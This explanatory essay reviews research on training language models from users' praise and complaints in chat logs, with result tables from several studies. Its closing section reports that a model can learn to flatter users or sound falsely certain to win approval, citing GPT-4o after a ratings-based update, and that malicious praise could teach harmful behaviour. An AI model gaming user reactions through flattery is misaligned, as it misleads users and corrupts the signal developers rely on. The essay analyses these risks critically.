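| Training data | GPT-4 | Eurus | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|
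| Random chats | 75% | 64% | 68% |
| Answers that users praised | 78% | 70% | 72% |
| Praised answers, then complaints as well | 79% | 74% | 75% |

Most of the gain therefore came from simply training on conversations. The users' praise added 3 to 6 percentage points, and their complaints added another 1 to 4.

Liu and colleagues doubted that imitating praised answers was safe, because users in LMSYS often praised a model for going along with a harmful request, some to encourage it to go further. They therefore focused on complaints and asked whether a complaint's content helps, beyond the fact that the user complained. GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to 20,000 prompts, and two older language models, Vicuna and Mistral, learned to imitate them. In one version GPT-4o-mini received only the original request, and in another it also received the first answer and the complaint.

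They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by people, and on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users. These are the results with conversations from WildChat, another public collection:

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
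| Original answers, marked as praised or criticised | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that take the complaint into account | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on the short questions but worsened performance on the detailed ones. Vicuna scored lower on WildBench than it had before this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way learns to guess what the user wants but hasn't said. This helps with vague questions but may stop the model from following precise instructions. Random requests with no feedback gave the best results on WildBench, because most of the benefit came from imitating a stronger model.

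### Whether the judges noticed the repairs

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, who also wrote the 2024 feedback study, argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) that automatic judges undervalue feedback. They planted errors in good answers, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. A large and a small language model then tried to improve each answer, both with and without feedback about the error. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints.

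An AI judge first decided whether each revision had dealt with the problem. In cases where only the revision made with feedback had succeeded, the judge then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback and chose the better one or called a tie.

| Test | Problem fixed with feedback | Problem fixed without | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 95.6% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
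| Planted errors, small model | 77.9% | 42.7% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, large model | 89% | 70% | 34% |
| Real complaints, small model | 53% | 26% | 54% |

The feedback helped in every row, but the judge often failed to prefer the answer that had fixed the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this is because models struggle to recognise a correction they couldn't have made themselves. In a further test, the large model judged the small model's revisions. It was right 88% of the time about errors it could fix unaided and 72% of the time about errors it could fix only with feedback.

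The evidence is strong for the planted errors, where human checks agreed closely with the AI judge about what had been fixed (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). For the real complaints, kappa was only 0.24, so those rows are rough estimates. The measure is also somewhat biased towards feedback, because an answer counts as fixed if it does what the feedback asked, and only one of the two revisions had access to the feedback.

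The argument explains one of Liu and colleagues' negative results well. They used a reward model to compare answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with and without the complaint. The answers that used the complaint won only 19% of the time when the reward model wasn't given the complaint, but 48% when it was. The poor WildBench scores are harder to explain this way, because they come from new questions, where there is no earlier complaint to show the judge. The 2026 study revised individual answers and did not train a model on them, so a complaint may be very useful for repairing one answer even if training on it does little to improve a model's answers to new questions.

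### Learning from its own users

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) didn't need an AI judge because they chose a task with a clear outcome. In their game, a person and a language model that can interpret images both see ten abstract shapes. The person knows which three to five are the targets and describes them in writing, and the model selects shapes. They win if the model selects exactly the targets within 20 turns.

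After each round of about 330 games, the original version of the model read what people had written after each selection and labelled the reaction positive or negative. It did not need to know the right shape, because a reply like "no, the other one" shows that the selection was wrong. The model then trained on the selections labelled positive before the next round.

| | First version | After six rounds |
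|---|---|---|
| Games won | 31% | 82% |
| Selections that matched a person's | 31% | 53% |
| Turns per game | 8.9 | 6.7 |

The score could also have risen because people learned to give better descriptions. To check this, Chen and colleagues brought back the first version during the last round. It won 33% of its games, almost the same as before, so the improvement came from the training. Pairs of people still did better, winning every game.

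Versions that also learned from negative reactions did worse than those that learned only from positive ones. A "no" rules out only one of a great many possible selections. This is a problem for learning from ordinary chat logs, where complaints are common and praise is rare. Chen and colleagues had plenty of positive labels because they also counted moving on to the next shape as a positive reaction.

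The game also suits the method because players can't win until every selection is right, which gives them good reason to point out mistakes. The model learned only this game, and Chen and colleagues think it probably lost some of its general ability.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) applies a similar idea to ordinary conversations, using each person's past conversations as well as their comments. It reports clear improvements over strong baselines in results for individual users, but its model learned from a fixed set of conversations and did not keep learning from new ones.

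Using a person's own history makes sense because much feedback is personal. In the 2026 study, an AI model classified only 48% of real complaints as ones that should change the answer for everybody. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, remembering this for that user is useful, but a chatbot that learned from it for all users would start leaving the cheese out of everyone's recipes.

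### Who gives feedback and who doesn't

Not all users give naturally occurring feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues searched a million conversations in 2024, of which only 334,319 went beyond one question and one answer. They found feedback in 115,312 of these, about a third of the longer conversations but less than 12% of the total. These counts are uncertain, since their search marked 134 passages as feedback in a sample where a person had found 101.

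Feedback collected from conversations misses people who ask one question and leave. A model trained on it will learn most from people who have long conversations, since Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the messages late in a conversation contained feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked their search for feedback only in English, so it is unclear how well it recognises a complaint in Japanese or Arabic.

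These studies counted messages, not ratings, so they don't show whether a thumbs-up button would have collected feedback from more people or given a more accurate picture. The balance between praise and criticism does seem to differ between buttons and messages. People who trained TAMER agents with buttons mostly praised them, whereas the chat logs contained about 15 times as much negative feedback as positive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain that users can get a better answer by correcting a model but gain nothing by thanking it. A developer who pooled button presses with chat messages would have to allow for this difference, or a model might look worse only because more of its feedback came from messages.

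### Silence, convenience and influence

A user who reads an answer and leaves may have found what they wanted or given up. Users also let many mistakes pass without comment. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a sample of 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, in which other researchers marked 48 errors but found only 11 cases of feedback. Counting silence as approval would have rewarded most of those errors.

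One option is to learn nothing from silence, as the original TAMER does. Chen and colleagues did this with the last selection in each game, since no reaction followed it. A developer could also wait for later evidence. If a user comes back the next day with the same question, the first answer probably failed. But this method misses users who gave up and never returned.

Users also accept things that are good enough. Suppose someone would value a perfect paragraph at 10 points and the chatbot's paragraph at 7, and that asking again would take effort equivalent to losing 4 points. Asking again would leave them with at most 6, so they keep the first paragraph. Their choice shows only that another attempt wasn't worth the effort, but a system trained to treat it as approval gets no signal that the paragraph could be better. Programmers may similarly accept a code suggestion because it saves typing,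 before they know whether it works.

Jeon and colleagues' formula can accommodate this if a designer adds the user's effort to the value of each option, but the designer then has to estimate that effort. It may be easier to check what happens to the text afterwards. If a programmer accepts ten lines and soon rewrites eight of them, the edits are better evidence of the suggestion's quality than the acceptance was, though neither reveals errors that the programmer never notices.

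The most serious problem is that a system can earn better reactions without doing better work. Users may ask a chatbot "are you sure?" less often if it sounds certain, whether or not it is right. They might also thank it more often if it flatters them. GPT-4o flattered people after an update that drew partly on users' ratings. Chen and colleagues also warn that a malicious user could teach a model harmful behaviour by praising harmful answers.

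Filtering out suspicious praise would help against malicious users, but not against a model that has learned to please ordinary ones. To detect such a model, a developer needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on how users react. Chen and colleagues could check whether their model selected more of the right shapes, which it would not have done if it had only learned to elicit approval. Most conversations have no such score, so the developer would have to pay people to check the answers or ask users directly whether the chatbot had solved their problem.
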